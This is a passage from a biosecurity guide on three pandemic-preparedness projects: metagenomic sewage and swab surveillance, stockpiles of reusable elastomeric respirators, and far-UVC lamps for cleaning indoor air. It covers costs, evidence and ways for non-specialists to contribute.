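Snyder-Beattie's plan, "The Four Pillars", sets a target of recognising any new pathogen at least a month before it would have infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, a month allows ten doublings, which multiply infections about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The alarm therefore has to come by the time about 0.1 per cent of people, or eight million, have caught the pathogen. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, so the margin would be slightly longer than a month.

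The pathogen keeps spreading while a sample travels to the laboratory and goes through the machines. The longer that takes, the rarer the pathogen must be when someone collects the sample:

| Time from sample to alarm | Growth in that time | Infections per million people when the sample is taken, for an alarm at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25-fold | About 40 |
| 7 days | 5-fold | About 200 |
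| 3 days | 2-fold | 500 |

Delay matters much less against a slow-spreading pathogen. One that doubled every two weeks would take 20 weeks to grow a thousandfold, and would double only once during a two-week delay.

### How much sequencing that takes

Viruses that infect people make up a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage. *Sequencing Swabs*, a post on the EA Forum, estimates that in a week when 1 per cent of people caught COVID-19, about one read in ten million would come from the virus. A billion reads would then include about 100 from the virus, or one if only 0.01 per cent of people had caught it. The number of reads required is the number of pathogen reads needed for a confident detection divided by the pathogen's share of the sample.

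That share varies widely from place to place. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* combined 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies with local infection figures for 11 viruses. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues wrote the paper, and most of them worked on SecureBio's detection team, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. At the same level of infection, the virus that causes COVID-19 made up a share about 600 times larger in one study than in another. Stormwater and farm waste dilute the sewage in some places, viruses decay on long journeys through the pipes, and laboratories prepare samples differently.

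They then estimated what it would cost each year to watch one site for a COVID-like virus, counting it as detected after 100 reads:

| Study used for the estimate | Detection at 1% infected | Detection at 0.01% infected | Detection at 0.01%, with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 |
| Southern California | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $287,000 |
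| Ohio | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion | Not tested |

Enrichment uses molecular baits to pull out the genetic material of about 40 chosen respiratory viruses. It makes surveillance affordable for those viruses, but it could make the unknown ones this project aims to find harder to detect. Viruses that people shed in faeces are cheap to detect without enrichment. In both Californian studies, the estimated cost of detecting norovirus at 0.01 per cent was under $150,000 a year.

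Sequencing keeps getting cheaper. By 2025 a billion pairs of reads cost under $1,000, about an eighth of what SecureBio had estimated two years earlier. At that price, the sequencing needed to detect a COVID-like virus at 0.1 per cent would cost roughly $220,000 to $900,000 a year at a site like the Californian ones. If results took a week, the virus would have to be detectable at a fifth of that level, and sequencing would cost about five times as much. A faster laboratory can therefore detect the virus by the same point with much less sequencing.

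### Sewage or swabs

A nasal swab from an infected person contains a much larger share of virus than sewage does. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* (Grimm and Bradshaw, 2024) estimates the difference for a COVID-like virus that infects 1 per cent of people in a week. A sequencing read from a typical pool of 100 swabs was 20 times more likely to come from the virus than a read from sewage. The figure rose to 145 times with 200 swabs and 485 times with 400. These estimates are rough because they rest on one virus and on data from patients, many of them in hospital, that the researchers adjusted to represent the general public.

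A pool of swabs may not include anyone who is infected. Grimm and Bradshaw found that about a third of 100-swab pools would contain no trace of the virus even when 1 per cent of people are infected. When 0.1 per cent are infected, 250 random swabs have only a 22 per cent chance of including an infected person, and 1,250 have a 71 per cent chance. At that rate, sewage from a city of a million would contain material from most of the 1,000 infected people, but heavily diluted.

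The two methods also detect different viruses. Sewage contains plenty of gut viruses but very few cold viruses. A virus that behaved like HIV might be hard to find with either method, and SecureBio has started studying whether to monitor donated blood. Aircraft sewage may combine some advantages of both methods. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026), a study with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo, found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the reads than in city sewage. The result is preliminary, but aircraft sewage also samples long-distance travellers, the people most likely to carry a new pathogen between countries.

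### What was running in late 2026

| Programme | Samples | Searches for | Scale | Can individuals volunteer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER (SecureBio and university partners) | City sewage | Anything with natural DNA or RNA, mainly viruses | 1,206 samples from 27 US sites by December 2025 | No, but it accepts new sewage sites |
| Zephyr (SecureBio) | Pooled nasal swabs | Anything with natural DNA or RNA, mainly viruses | Over 16,000 swabs by March 2026 | Yes, in and around Boston |
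| Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance (CDC) | Swabs and aircraft sewage | Chosen pathogens | Over a million travellers since 2021 | Yes, on arrival at some US airports |
| National Wastewater Surveillance System (CDC) | City sewage | Chosen pathogens | All 50 states | No |

The figures for CASPER come from *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). By March 2026, CASPER's 1.3 trillion reads made up most of the metagenomic sewage data in the main public archive. According to SecureBio, the network had detected measles 21 times, once from a single case among more than a million people. Nobody has checked how many measles cases it missed, so these detections don't show how sensitive it is.

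At a site downstream from an international airport, CASPER also detected a mumps virus that exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States. Its search for engineered sequences found an altered cytomegalovirus, which turned out to be a harmless product of nearby vaccine research. These detections are good evidence that the method can spot unusual sequences, but weaker evidence that it would detect a real attack, because there has been no dangerous engineered virus to find.

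The network's main shortcoming has been speed. It usually took about 14 days to get from sample to result, and its record in March 2026 was seven. The OpenAI Foundation has since given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the time to three days within a year, raise output to 80 billion read pairs a week, and collect swabs in three more cities. The money will also pay outside consultants to look for gaps an attacker could use. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risks as well (Project 4). It says that a separate team does that work and that the grant puts no limits on what it publishes.

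The CDC's traveller programme has the most volunteers but isn't a metagenomic programme. Laboratories run PCR tests on the samples and sequence only those that test positive for particular pathogens. This is useful for tracking variants, and MLO's *CDC's TGS program reaches volunteer milestone* (2026) lists the early detection of a new influenza strain among the programme's results. But the programme would probably miss a pathogen that nobody had thought to test for. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes upgrading it by spending $44 million to sequence everything in swabs from 20 airports. IFP's simulations suggest this would reveal a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015 per cent of air travellers had caught it. The President's budget request for 2027 includes metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry, but the request doesn't guarantee funding.

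The UK Health Security Agency has been developing sewage monitoring for emerging pathogens with money from a government biosecurity fund, according to Healthcare Management's *Wastewater monitoring techniques could catch pandemic threats early*. The British government also announced in late 2024 that it would extend a programme that sequences samples from patients with severe respiratory infections to as many as 30 hospitals. That would shorten the search for an unknown cause of illness, but only after patients had reached hospital. Danish researchers have sequenced sewage from 101 countries, mostly to study antibiotic resistance. Few if any countries appear to have a national metagenomic system fast enough to meet the 0.1 per cent target.

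### Would anyone act on an alarm?

Early detection saves lives only if people act on it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, which allowed laboratories everywhere to test for it. Most Western governments waited until March to take strong measures, even though patients were already dying. That delay of about two months was twice the warning time the 0.1 per cent target is meant to provide. If a pathogen spread without early symptoms, officials would have to act on sequence data before anyone was visibly ill.

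Local officials can't respond to an unknown pathogen alone. Anna Kaplan, who directs epidemiology for the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Cambridge Day (2026) that she might check SecureBio's data as part of a weekly review, but that it was "hard to imagine a response limited to the city level". Health departments already know how to respond to measles, but for an unknown sequence, somebody would have to decide in advance who confirms it, who designs a PCR test to find carriers, and what evidence is enough to hand out respirators (Project 6). Without such a plan, better detection might achieve very little. Writing a plan costs far less than sequencing, so it makes sense to do both.

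False alarms could make officials less willing to act. Suppose a dangerous unknown pathogen appears once in 30 years and the system raises one serious false alarm a year. About 30 of every 31 alarms would be false, and officials would reasonably learn to ignore them. The National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) warns that sewage surveillance is much less certain for emerging threats than for familiar diseases. Cheap checks, such as sequencing a second sample or looking for the same sequence in other cities, help. SecureBio's analysts also use AI models to sort flagged reads, which has cut the amount people need to review by about 80 per cent.

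Privacy is easier to manage. A nasal swab contains the donor's own DNA, and some people approached in Boston have worried about cloning. SecureBio doesn't record donors' names, has approval from an ethics board, and removes human sequences before publishing. City sewage mixes waste from so many people that it reveals little about any of them, but sewage from one prison or office could reveal a lot about a small group. Programmes that sample single buildings should have stricter rules about who sees the results.

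The money could also do more elsewhere. IFP suggests spending up to $100 million a year on a national system. By the superforecasters' estimates in the first section, catastrophes from engineered pathogens would kill about 80,000 people a year on average this century. The best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so to match them the system would have to prevent about a quarter of those deaths, which is implausible for one country's early warning system. But American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, and by that standard saving ten lives a year would justify the spending. The case is strong if the money would otherwise go to other domestic programmes, but weaker for a donor who could fund malaria nets, unless the donor gives a lot of weight to future generations.

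### What a non-specialist can do

Giving a swab is the quickest way to contribute, and two programmes accept them from the public. Zephyr's staff stand at train stations and other public places in Boston and Cambridge on most weekdays and pay $2 for a swab that takes a few seconds. The laboratory pools the swabs, so donors don't get a diagnosis. International travellers arriving at a participating US airport can give the CDC programme two swabs and answer a short survey (*US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants*, 2026). The CDC programme was still publishing data in mid-November 2026. Each swab has a small effect, since Zephyr collects more than 200 on a good day.

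A person who can offer a whole site contributes more. Zephyr has discussed sampling with private employers, including Google's office in Cambridge, and an office manager or conference organiser in the area could propose the same. In other cities, it makes sense to ask SecureBio first whether one of its three new locations is nearby. CASPER has invited local health departments and academics to share sewage samples, so a resident could suggest this to the manager of a treatment plant, who would have to agree. Samples from a large city that the network doesn't cover would be most useful.

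Programmers and statisticians can help with the analysis without a biology degree. Kaufman, who co-leads SecureBio's detection work, was a software engineer at Google. SecureBio publishes its main software and much of its data, and the problems are often ordinary engineering ones. For example, SecureBio's search for engineered sequences slowed from seconds to hours as the data grew, until the team rewrote part of it and cut the time to a few minutes. A volunteer could ask the team what it needs, then work on a similar bottleneck or test ways of spotting sequences that are becoming more common in the public data. Anyone who finds an alarming sequence should tell SecureBio privately before posting about it, since it is much more likely to be a vaccine strain than an attack. For people with a more developed idea, *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) announced a first call for proposals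 on pathogen-agnostic detection from Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, and later calls may follow.

Ordinary citizens can probably help most by influencing public budgets. The CDC built its national sewage monitoring system with more than $500 million in emergency money, and a joint letter published by the National Environmental Health Association (NEHA) warned that no money was left to sustain it after 30 September 2026. The American Society for Microbiology and other groups asked Congress for at least $120 million in a request published in April (ASM, 2026). After checking what the programme has received for 2027, Americans can ask their representatives for permanent funding, with a share for metagenomic sequencing. The existing system tests only for known pathogens, but it already has the collection points, couriers and trained staff that a broader one would need, and these would be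 slow and expensive to rebuild.

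## Project 6: Stockpiles of reusable respirators

An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. This project aims to stockpile enough of them for essential workers to stay on the job during a pandemic that kills many of the people it infects.

### Why masks, and for whom

Breathing is the hardest route of infection to block, partly because the lungs expose a surface about the size of a tennis court to the air. That is roughly 10,000 times the area of the eyes, which people can shield with goggles or a plastic visor. Rich countries have largely ended waterborne epidemics but still have respiratory pandemics.

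Most people could avoid a human-to-human pathogen by staying at home, but only while others kept supplying food, water and power. BlueDot, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI safety and biosecurity, describes a scenario in which workers stop going to work because they expect to catch a deadly disease and infect their families. People without food or heating then leave their homes and catch it anyway. BlueDot guesses that 30 per cent or more of the population might die in such a scenario. That figure isn't based on a published model, but the sequence of events is plausible. US government planners expect up to 40 per cent of workers to be absent in an extreme pandemic.

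Only a minority of workers would need masks. Snyder-Beattie cites studies estimating that 12 million to 45 million Americans would need them, or roughly 4 to 13 per cent of the population. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific used a broader definition of essential work and recommended storing 58 million elastomeric respirators, enough for 150 days, allowing for some loss and damage.

### Protection and cost

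"The Four Pillars" compares five kinds of equipment. The table lists the paper's estimates alongside the protection factors that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lets employers assume.

| Equipment | Protection factor in "The Four Pillars" | OSHA's figure | Price each | Cost per person per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | None | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
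| Disposable N95 | 10–100 | 10 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100–1,000 or more | 10 | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator, in which a fan blows filtered air to the face | About 10,000 | 25–1,000, depending on design | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Full suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | 10,000 | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

OSHA's figures are much lower because OSHA chose values that nearly all trained wearers with a well-fitting mask would reach, so a typical wearer gets more protection. It based them on studies that sampled the air inside and outside masks while people worked. The figure of 100 for elastomerics is closer to the result of a fit test, a short check in which a technician measures leakage while the wearer moves and talks. In the United States, a half-mask has to score at least 100 to pass, and OSHA then assumes only a tenth of that on the job.

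OSHA gives N95s and elastomerics the same protection factor, but elastomerics probably protect better in practice. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting at Johns Hopkins University where an expert compared the two in simulated pandemics. A well-fitted N95 protected workers in most scenarios, but not when they shared a workspace for a long time. Elastomerics did better across the scenarios because less air leaked around the edges. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis that found N95s inadequate for indoor workers if a virus was as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza.

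If an infected person and a neighbour both wear masks that filter inhaled and exhaled air by a factor of 100, the neighbour's exposure falls by a factor of 10,000, which Snyder-Beattie thinks would stop even measles. With OSHA's figure of 10 for each mask, exposure would fall by a factor of only 100. That would still prevent most infections from brief contact, but perhaps not between colleagues who share a small control room for a whole shift.

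### The effect of taking the mask off

Wearing time can matter more than the quality of the mask. Suppose a worker wears a mask with a protection factor of 1,000 for 95 per cent of an eight-hour shift and takes it off in the same air for the other 24 minutes. They breathe in about 5.1 per cent of the particles they would have inhaled without a mask, with 5 per cent coming from those 24 minutes and 0.1 per cent through the mask. The overall protection factor is only about 20 (1 ÷ 0.051).

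| Protection factor of the mask | Off for 24 minutes of the shift (worn 95%) | Off for 5 minutes (worn 99%) | Off for 30 seconds (worn 99.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 17 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 91 | 500 |

Replacing a mask that has a protection factor of 100 with one that has a factor of 1,000 barely reduces the exposure of someone who takes it off to eat lunch in contaminated air. A clean place to eat would help far more, so better masks are worth their price only for people who also have somewhere safe to take them off.

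### What a stockpile would cost

Forty million masks at $50 each would cost $2 billion, which Snyder-Beattie notes is less than the price of one B-2 bomber. He suggests that the United States could stockpile 30 million by the end of 2027 for under $500 million. Each mask would have to cost less than about $17, even if storage and delivery were free.

Masks currently cost more than that, typically $20 to $40 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that using food-grade instead of medical-grade silicone, fitting one filter instead of two, and ordering in bulk would bring the price down to $10. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make elastomerics for under $5, though a cheap mask would still have to pass fit tests. If the price stayed at $30,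 $500 million would buy about 17 million masks, still more than the lowest estimate of how many workers need one.

Some people can't wear a tight-fitting mask, so Gryphon Scientific recommended that powered respirators make up 10 per cent of the stockpile. Six million of these at $600 each would cost $3.6 billion, more than the $2.9 billion for all 58 million elastomeric masks at $50 each. A cheap powered respirator would therefore cut the total cost more than a cheaper elastomeric mask would.

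Elastomerics still compare well with N95s. Walker and colleagues cite figures showing that, in a pandemic, N95s would cost $62.50 to $392.50 per person per year and elastomerics $30 to $180. That is a saving of about half, less than the tenfold or hundredfold saving suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview. The difference in storage is larger, as elastomerics take up about 1.5 per cent of the warehouse space needed for an equivalent supply of N95s. They also make existing N95 supplies last longer. The American College of Surgeons' *Reusable elastomeric masks provide a more durable, less costly, longer-term option* (2020) reports that introducing them cut the number of N95s health workers needed by nearly 95 per cent in one month.

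### Where stockpiles stand in late 2026

In 2022, the US national stockpile held about 540 million N95s. The Federation of American Scientists counts about 50 million essential workers, so if each used one a day, the masks would last less than 11 days. BlueDot knew of no stockpile for essential workers outside health care.

The stockpile has never had a specific mandate to include protective equipment. It has traditionally held vaccines, drugs and other products that are not sold commercially. It bought masks with emergency money that has since run out. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed a first purchase of 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, enough for many of the hospital workers at highest risk in the first months of an outbreak.

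Federal policy has since moved towards leaving masks to the states. *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program*, a page from ASPR, the agency that runs the national stockpile, says that states, tribes and some cities are to keep their own stores of commercially available supplies, including protective equipment. The programme follows an executive order of March 2025. In September 2026, ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) confirmed that the national stockpile gives priority to specialised medical products. A small state can manage its own store, as North Dakota did when it expanded one that began in a garage into a statewide one. But pathogens, the power grid and the food supply all cross state lines, so a patchwork of state stores would leave gaps that affect everyone.

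ProEquip, a group that Coefficient Giving funds, is using philanthropic money to work towards storing and distributing enough equipment for essential workers across the United States. The 2026 list of projects includes similar efforts elsewhere. The goal is for at least three countries with a combined population of 500 million or more to hold enough respirators by the end of 2027 to protect all their critical workers for six months. N95s, powered respirators and elastomerics all count, and the money can come from governments or private sources. No country is known to meet that standard with reusable respirators.

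Stockpiles can be mismanaged after they are bought. *Poor oversight and vague outlines* (Smith, 2026) reports that Canada's auditor general found in October 2026 that the national health agency had not managed its emergency stockpile effectively. Canadian press coverage described a federal reserve overflowing with expired protective equipment from the COVID-19 pandemic. The government accepted the auditor's recommendations, according to *Auditor General Finds Costly Failures in Canadian Emergency Medical Stockpile* (NetNewsLedger, 2026). In April, *UK Health Security Agency to expand PPE stockpile* (Hornbeck, 2026) reported that Britain plans to maintain protective equipment stockpiles as part of a £1 billion health protection programme.

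Elastomerics would ease the expiry problem but not remove it. Snyder-Beattie gives a shelf life of 20 years for one model, on the basis of current testing, and would like to see more tests. The Federation of American Scientists gives 10 years for the rubber facepiece and five for the filters, about the same as an N95. If the Federation is right, a government that wanted 20 years of cover would have to replace the facepieces once and the filters three times. It would have to keep funding those replacements long after people had stopped thinking about the last pandemic.

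### Fit, valves and comfort

Any gap between the mask and the face lets in unfiltered air. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) explains that wearers must be clean-shaven, and that piercings, heavy make-up or scars can break the seal. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the model he favours fits 90 per cent of faces at the first attempt. That is good for a mask that people put on without training, but if 30 million workers wore it, three million would have a leak. Stockpiles therefore need several sizes or models and simple instructions for checking the seal.

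Many elastomerics have an exhalation valve, which makes breathing easier but lets the wearer's breath out unfiltered. A valve doesn't reduce the wearer's own protection much. But if an infected person's mask has one, the two masks together protect the other person little more than their own mask would alone, and the factor of 10,000 shrinks towards 100. Newer models filter the air in both directions, so a stockpile meant for human-to-human threats should consist of those.

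The usual objection to elastomerics is comfort. They muffle speech, collect condensation and look alarming to patients. Snyder-Beattie says that health workers don't like wearing them, but surveys are more encouraging. In a 2016 survey of 1,152 health workers, respondents preferred elastomerics to N95s for high-risk situations. In a larger survey in 2021, about half preferred an elastomeric or powered respirator to an N95, and difficulty communicating was the most common complaint about elastomerics. Much of this research comes from hospitals that had already chosen to adopt the masks, so workers elsewhere might be less keen. *Innovating Respirators*, a preprint, concludes that no product yet combines high protection, comfort, a universal fit and a low price.

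People would probably wear masks more carefully against a visibly lethal disease than they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many left their noses uncovered. Careful use would be harder to sustain against a pathogen that spreads for months without symptoms, because workers would have to keep their masks on while everyone around them seemed healthy.

### Getting masks to workers

Snyder-Beattie's goal is for most of the world's critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours of needing one. He imagines them waking up to find a mask on the doorstep. The delivery is ordinary logistics, but the organisers would need an up-to-date list of the workers and their addresses, which is hard to compile during an emergency.

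Storing the masks at workplaces avoids that problem. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that employers in critical industries hold one reusable respirator per essential worker, as a condition of receiving federal preparedness money. Each mask takes up about as much space as a large coffee mug. An employer could also pay a distributor to hold the stock, although deliveries might fail in a severe pandemic.

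Safety rules could slow the distribution of elastomeric respirators, because American employers who hand them out normally have to run a full respiratory protection programme, including medical evaluations. OSHA has relaxed these requirements in past pandemics, and the federation wants it to announce in advance when it would do so again. This would cost almost nothing and remove one reason for employers to hesitate.

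### Respirators made from household items

If the stockpiles run short, people will have to make their own respirators. Under the 2026 list's target, untrained people should be able to do this by the end of 2027 using only things found in more than 80 per cent of American homes. The respirator should cut the wearer's exposure to particles up to 10 micrometres across by a factor of 1,000 throughout four hours of continuous wear. That is ten times the factor of 100 expected of a stockpiled mask, because the target is meant for environment-to-human threats, where there is no infected person to wear a second mask.

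A respirator that cuts exposure by a factor of 1,000 leaves almost no room for error. Over four hours, the wearer inhales about as many particles as they would in 14 seconds without it (14,400 seconds ÷ 1,000), so lifting it once to scratch an itch could double the dose.

In published tests, improvised masks have fallen far short of the target. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at the University of North Carolina tried several ways of tightening a surgical mask, including rubber bands and a sleeve of nylon stocking. The best kept out about 80 per cent of particles, a protection factor of five. Those particles were much smaller than 10 micrometres and harder to stop, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still large.

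Tightening a mask probably won't be enough, because each breath draws unfiltered air in through any gap. A more promising approach is to copy a powered respirator by using a fan or vacuum cleaner to push filtered air into a hood. The pressure inside the hood forces air out through the gaps. Someone who has an elastomeric respirator could wear it under the hood. If the hood provided a protection factor of 30 and the respirator a factor of 100, together they would provide about 3,000. Nobody has yet published a design that meets the target when untrained people use it.

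### What a non-specialist can do

The simplest step is to buy a reusable mask while masks are easy to get. It should filter both inhaled and exhaled air and take high-grade particle filters, labelled P100 in the United States and P3 in Europe. The wearer should check the seal every time by covering the filters with both hands and breathing in gently, which should pull the mask against the face and hold it there. A fit-testing kit gives a better check by spraying a bitter mist around the wearer's head, which the wearer can taste if the mask leaks. A workplace or a group of neighbours could share one kit and try several models. The filters last about six to twelve months in use, so it is worth keeping a spare set and writing the expiry date on the box.

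Asking an employer to stockpile masks can protect many more people. Suppose a water company needs 500 staff to supply a million customers. Masks for the staff at $40 each would cost $20,000, or two cents per customer. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that reusable masks cost about $3 per worker per year and that one infected employee costs $340 a day, so avoiding one sick day a year would pay for about 113 workers' masks. An employee could ask whether the company has a reusable mask for everyone who can't work from home, when the filters expire, and whether staff have tried the masks on. CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* advises employers with a fit-testing programme to store the same models their staff tested.

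Hospital staff in California and New York are particularly well placed to press their employers to switch to reusable respirators. Both states require hospitals to keep between one and three months' supply of protective equipment, and most hospitals still meet the rule with disposable masks, largely because they seldom review what they buy. Switching would probably save them money. Organised workers can influence stockpiling policy, and the California Nurses Association was the main force behind that state's stockpiling laws.

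Residents can ask their state or local health department whether it has a stockpile, whether the stockpile includes reusable respirators, and whether it covers people who run water and power plants as well as hospital staff. American officials who want to start one can get planning help from ASPR. ProEquip is a good first contact for people outside the United States who want to set up a national stockpile. BlueDot counted fewer than ten people working full-time on pandemic masks and is looking for experienced entrepreneurs. People who have run factories or supply chains would be especially useful. Donors can support campaigns for better government purchasing, which the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge considers promising.

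Testing homemade designs suits people who like to build things. A cheap particle counter (Project 8) can compare the air inside a hood with the air in the room, which is much easier than measuring inside a tight mask. Testers should give the instructions to friends who have never seen the design, since the target depends on what untrained people can do, and should publish failures as well as successes. They must never wear a sealed hood without a working air supply, because they could suffocate, and should have someone with them during every test. They should also avoid filter materials that shed fibres, such as loose insulation. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team offers funding and advice to people who want to lead this work.

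## Project 7: Far-UVC light and other ways to clean indoor air

Respirators (Project 6) protect people only while they wear them, and hardly anyone will wear one through a meal or a church service. This project aims to clean the air in shared buildings so that people infect each other less often without having to do anything. More ventilation would help, but heating or cooling that much outdoor air is expensive. The main alternatives are filters, which trap particles, and ultraviolet light, which inactivates the microbes in them.

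### How far-UVC inactivates microbes

Ultraviolet C (UVC) is light with a wavelength between 100 and 280 nanometres. The sun emits it, but the upper atmosphere filters it out, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Fact sheet UV-C disinfection devices for domestic use* (2026). UVC damages microbes' genetic material and proteins, which stops them reproducing. Ordinary germicidal lamps emit it at 254 nanometres. Light at this wavelength also reaches living cells in the skin and eyes and can cause painful burns, so installers aim the lamps above people's heads, enclose them, or run them only in empty rooms.

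Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, about 200 to 235 nanometres, and most lamps emit it at 222. Biological material absorbs it so strongly that it can't penetrate far. According to *Far-UVC light*, the light can cross a bacterium or virus, which is typically a micrometre wide or less, but not the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears on the eye. People can therefore stay in the room while the lamp shines on them. Far-UVC should also work on mirror bacteria (Project 2), because mirror-image molecules absorb ordinary light just as natural ones do.

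The damage depends on the dose, which is the intensity of the light multiplied by the exposure time. In the same study, 1.6 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) inactivated 95 per cent of airborne influenza virus, and each further dose of that size would inactivate 95 per cent of what was left. *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses* (Buonanno, Welch and colleagues, 2020) reports that inactivating 99.9 per cent of two coronaviruses took 1.2 and 1.7 mJ/cm². A lamp that lit a room at an average of one microwatt per square centimetre would deliver those doses in 20 to 30 minutes.

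### Exposure limits and ozone

The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), whose advice EU law follows, allows people 23 mJ/cm² of 222-nanometre light over eight hours. The ACGIH, an American body, used to recommend the same limit but now allows 160 mJ/cm² for the eyes and 479 for the skin (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*). A lamp that meets the American guidance could expose someone's eyes to about seven times the ICNIRP limit. Both limits apply to the dose a person receives, and people who move around receive much less than someone who stands under the lamp all day.

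The evidence on safety is reassuring but incomplete. *Ocular safety of 222-nm far-ultraviolet-c full-room germicidal irradiation* reports no significant changes over 36 months of eye examinations, but the exposures stayed within the older, lower limit. A review, *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies*, concludes that the evidence supports using the lamps within existing guidelines. Nobody has yet followed people for decades at exposures near the new American limits. Germany's radiation protection commission (SSK) warns in *Risks of using far-UVC radiation for disinfection in the presence of people* (2023) that the limits may not adequately protect workers who are unusually sensitive to ultraviolet light.

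The light can also start chemical reactions in the air that form ozone, which irritates the lungs, and then fine particles (Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*). Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026, *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*) installed lamps in Danish care homes, and their first ozone readings were too low for the instrument to detect. They then began a fuller study, because most earlier evidence came from small, empty rooms. Fresh air carries ozone away, so the lamps are least suitable for small rooms with little ventilation.

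### Equivalent air changes

Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour. One air change is enough fresh air to fill the room once. Because fresh air mixes with stale air, one change removes only about 63 per cent of the particles in the room. A device's equivalent air changes per hour are the rate of fresh-air ventilation that would remove airborne pathogens as fast as the device does, so they can be added to the room's actual ventilation rate. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, doubling the total air changes per hour halves the amount of virus in the air.

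The best-known test of far-UVC took place at the University of Leeds, in a 32-cubic-metre chamber with three air changes an hour. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) reports that, while the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* was continuously released, five ceiling lamps cut the live bacteria in the air by 98.4 per cent. With only 1.6 per cent left, the total removal rate must have risen 62.5-fold (1 ÷ 0.016), from three air changes an hour to about 187, so the lamps added the equivalent of about 184. Small errors in the 1.6 per cent change this estimate a lot, and its plausible range was 128 to 322.

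Few real rooms would do as well, because the chamber was the size of a small bedroom, its air was well mixed and the lamps were bright. At a height of 1.7 metres, the eight-hour dose directly under a lamp was 415 mJ/cm², which is within the American limit for skin but well above the limit for eyes. The average dose at that height was 78 mJ/cm². At a much dimmer setting, chosen to meet the ICNIRP limit, the lamps cut the bacteria by 92 per cent and added about 35 air changes. Influenza viruses and coronaviruses are more sensitive to far-UVC than these bacteria, so the lamps would probably have worked better against them.

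Eadie and colleagues estimated that a portable air purifier would add 6 to 15 air changes in the same chamber. That would have cut the bacteria by 67 to 84 per cent.

### One room in numbers

Offices typically have 1.5 air changes an hour, houses 0.5, and hospitals and aircraft 10 to 20, according to an editorial note in Complex Systems' *The economics of putting germicidal light in every room*, an interview with the sellers of the Aerolamp, a far-UVC lamp that costs about $500. The note lists a CDC target of five. In a meeting room of 75 cubic metres (6 by 5 by 2.5 metres) with 1.5 air changes an hour, a purifier that cleans 300 cubic metres an hour would add four more (300 ÷ 75).

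Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio (Project 5) used a computer model to estimate how well one Aerolamp would clean the air in a room of this size. The median across 25 microbes was 11.6 equivalent air changes for a new lamp and averaged 9.8 over 11,000 hours as the lamp faded. Results for a new lamp ranged from 0.4 for the least sensitive microbe to 44 for the most sensitive.

The table assumes that someone in the room would have a 30 per cent chance of catching the disease from the shared air if nothing cleaned it.

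| Equipment | Total air changes per hour | Live microbes left in the air | Chance of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 100% | 30% |
| Purifier | 5.5 | 27% | 9% |
| Aerolamp, typical microbe | 11.3 | 13% | 5% |
| Aerolamp, least sensitive microbe | 1.9 | 77% | 24% |
| Purifier and Aerolamp, typical microbe | 15.3 | 10% | 3% |

The lamp's advantage is a computer model's estimate and depends on the office's low ventilation. If the office already had five air changes an hour, the lamp would leave 34 per cent of the microbes in the air instead of 13. The fourth row matters most for an unknown pathogen, because nobody could say in advance how sensitive it would be to the light. A filter traps particles whatever microbe they carry, so using both is the safest choice.

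The table also leaves out close contact. With 5.5 air changes an hour, particles stay in the air for about 11 minutes on average, while a breath can reach someone sitting opposite in seconds. Even with the 187 air changes an hour in the Leeds chamber, the average would be about 19 seconds.

### Trials in care homes

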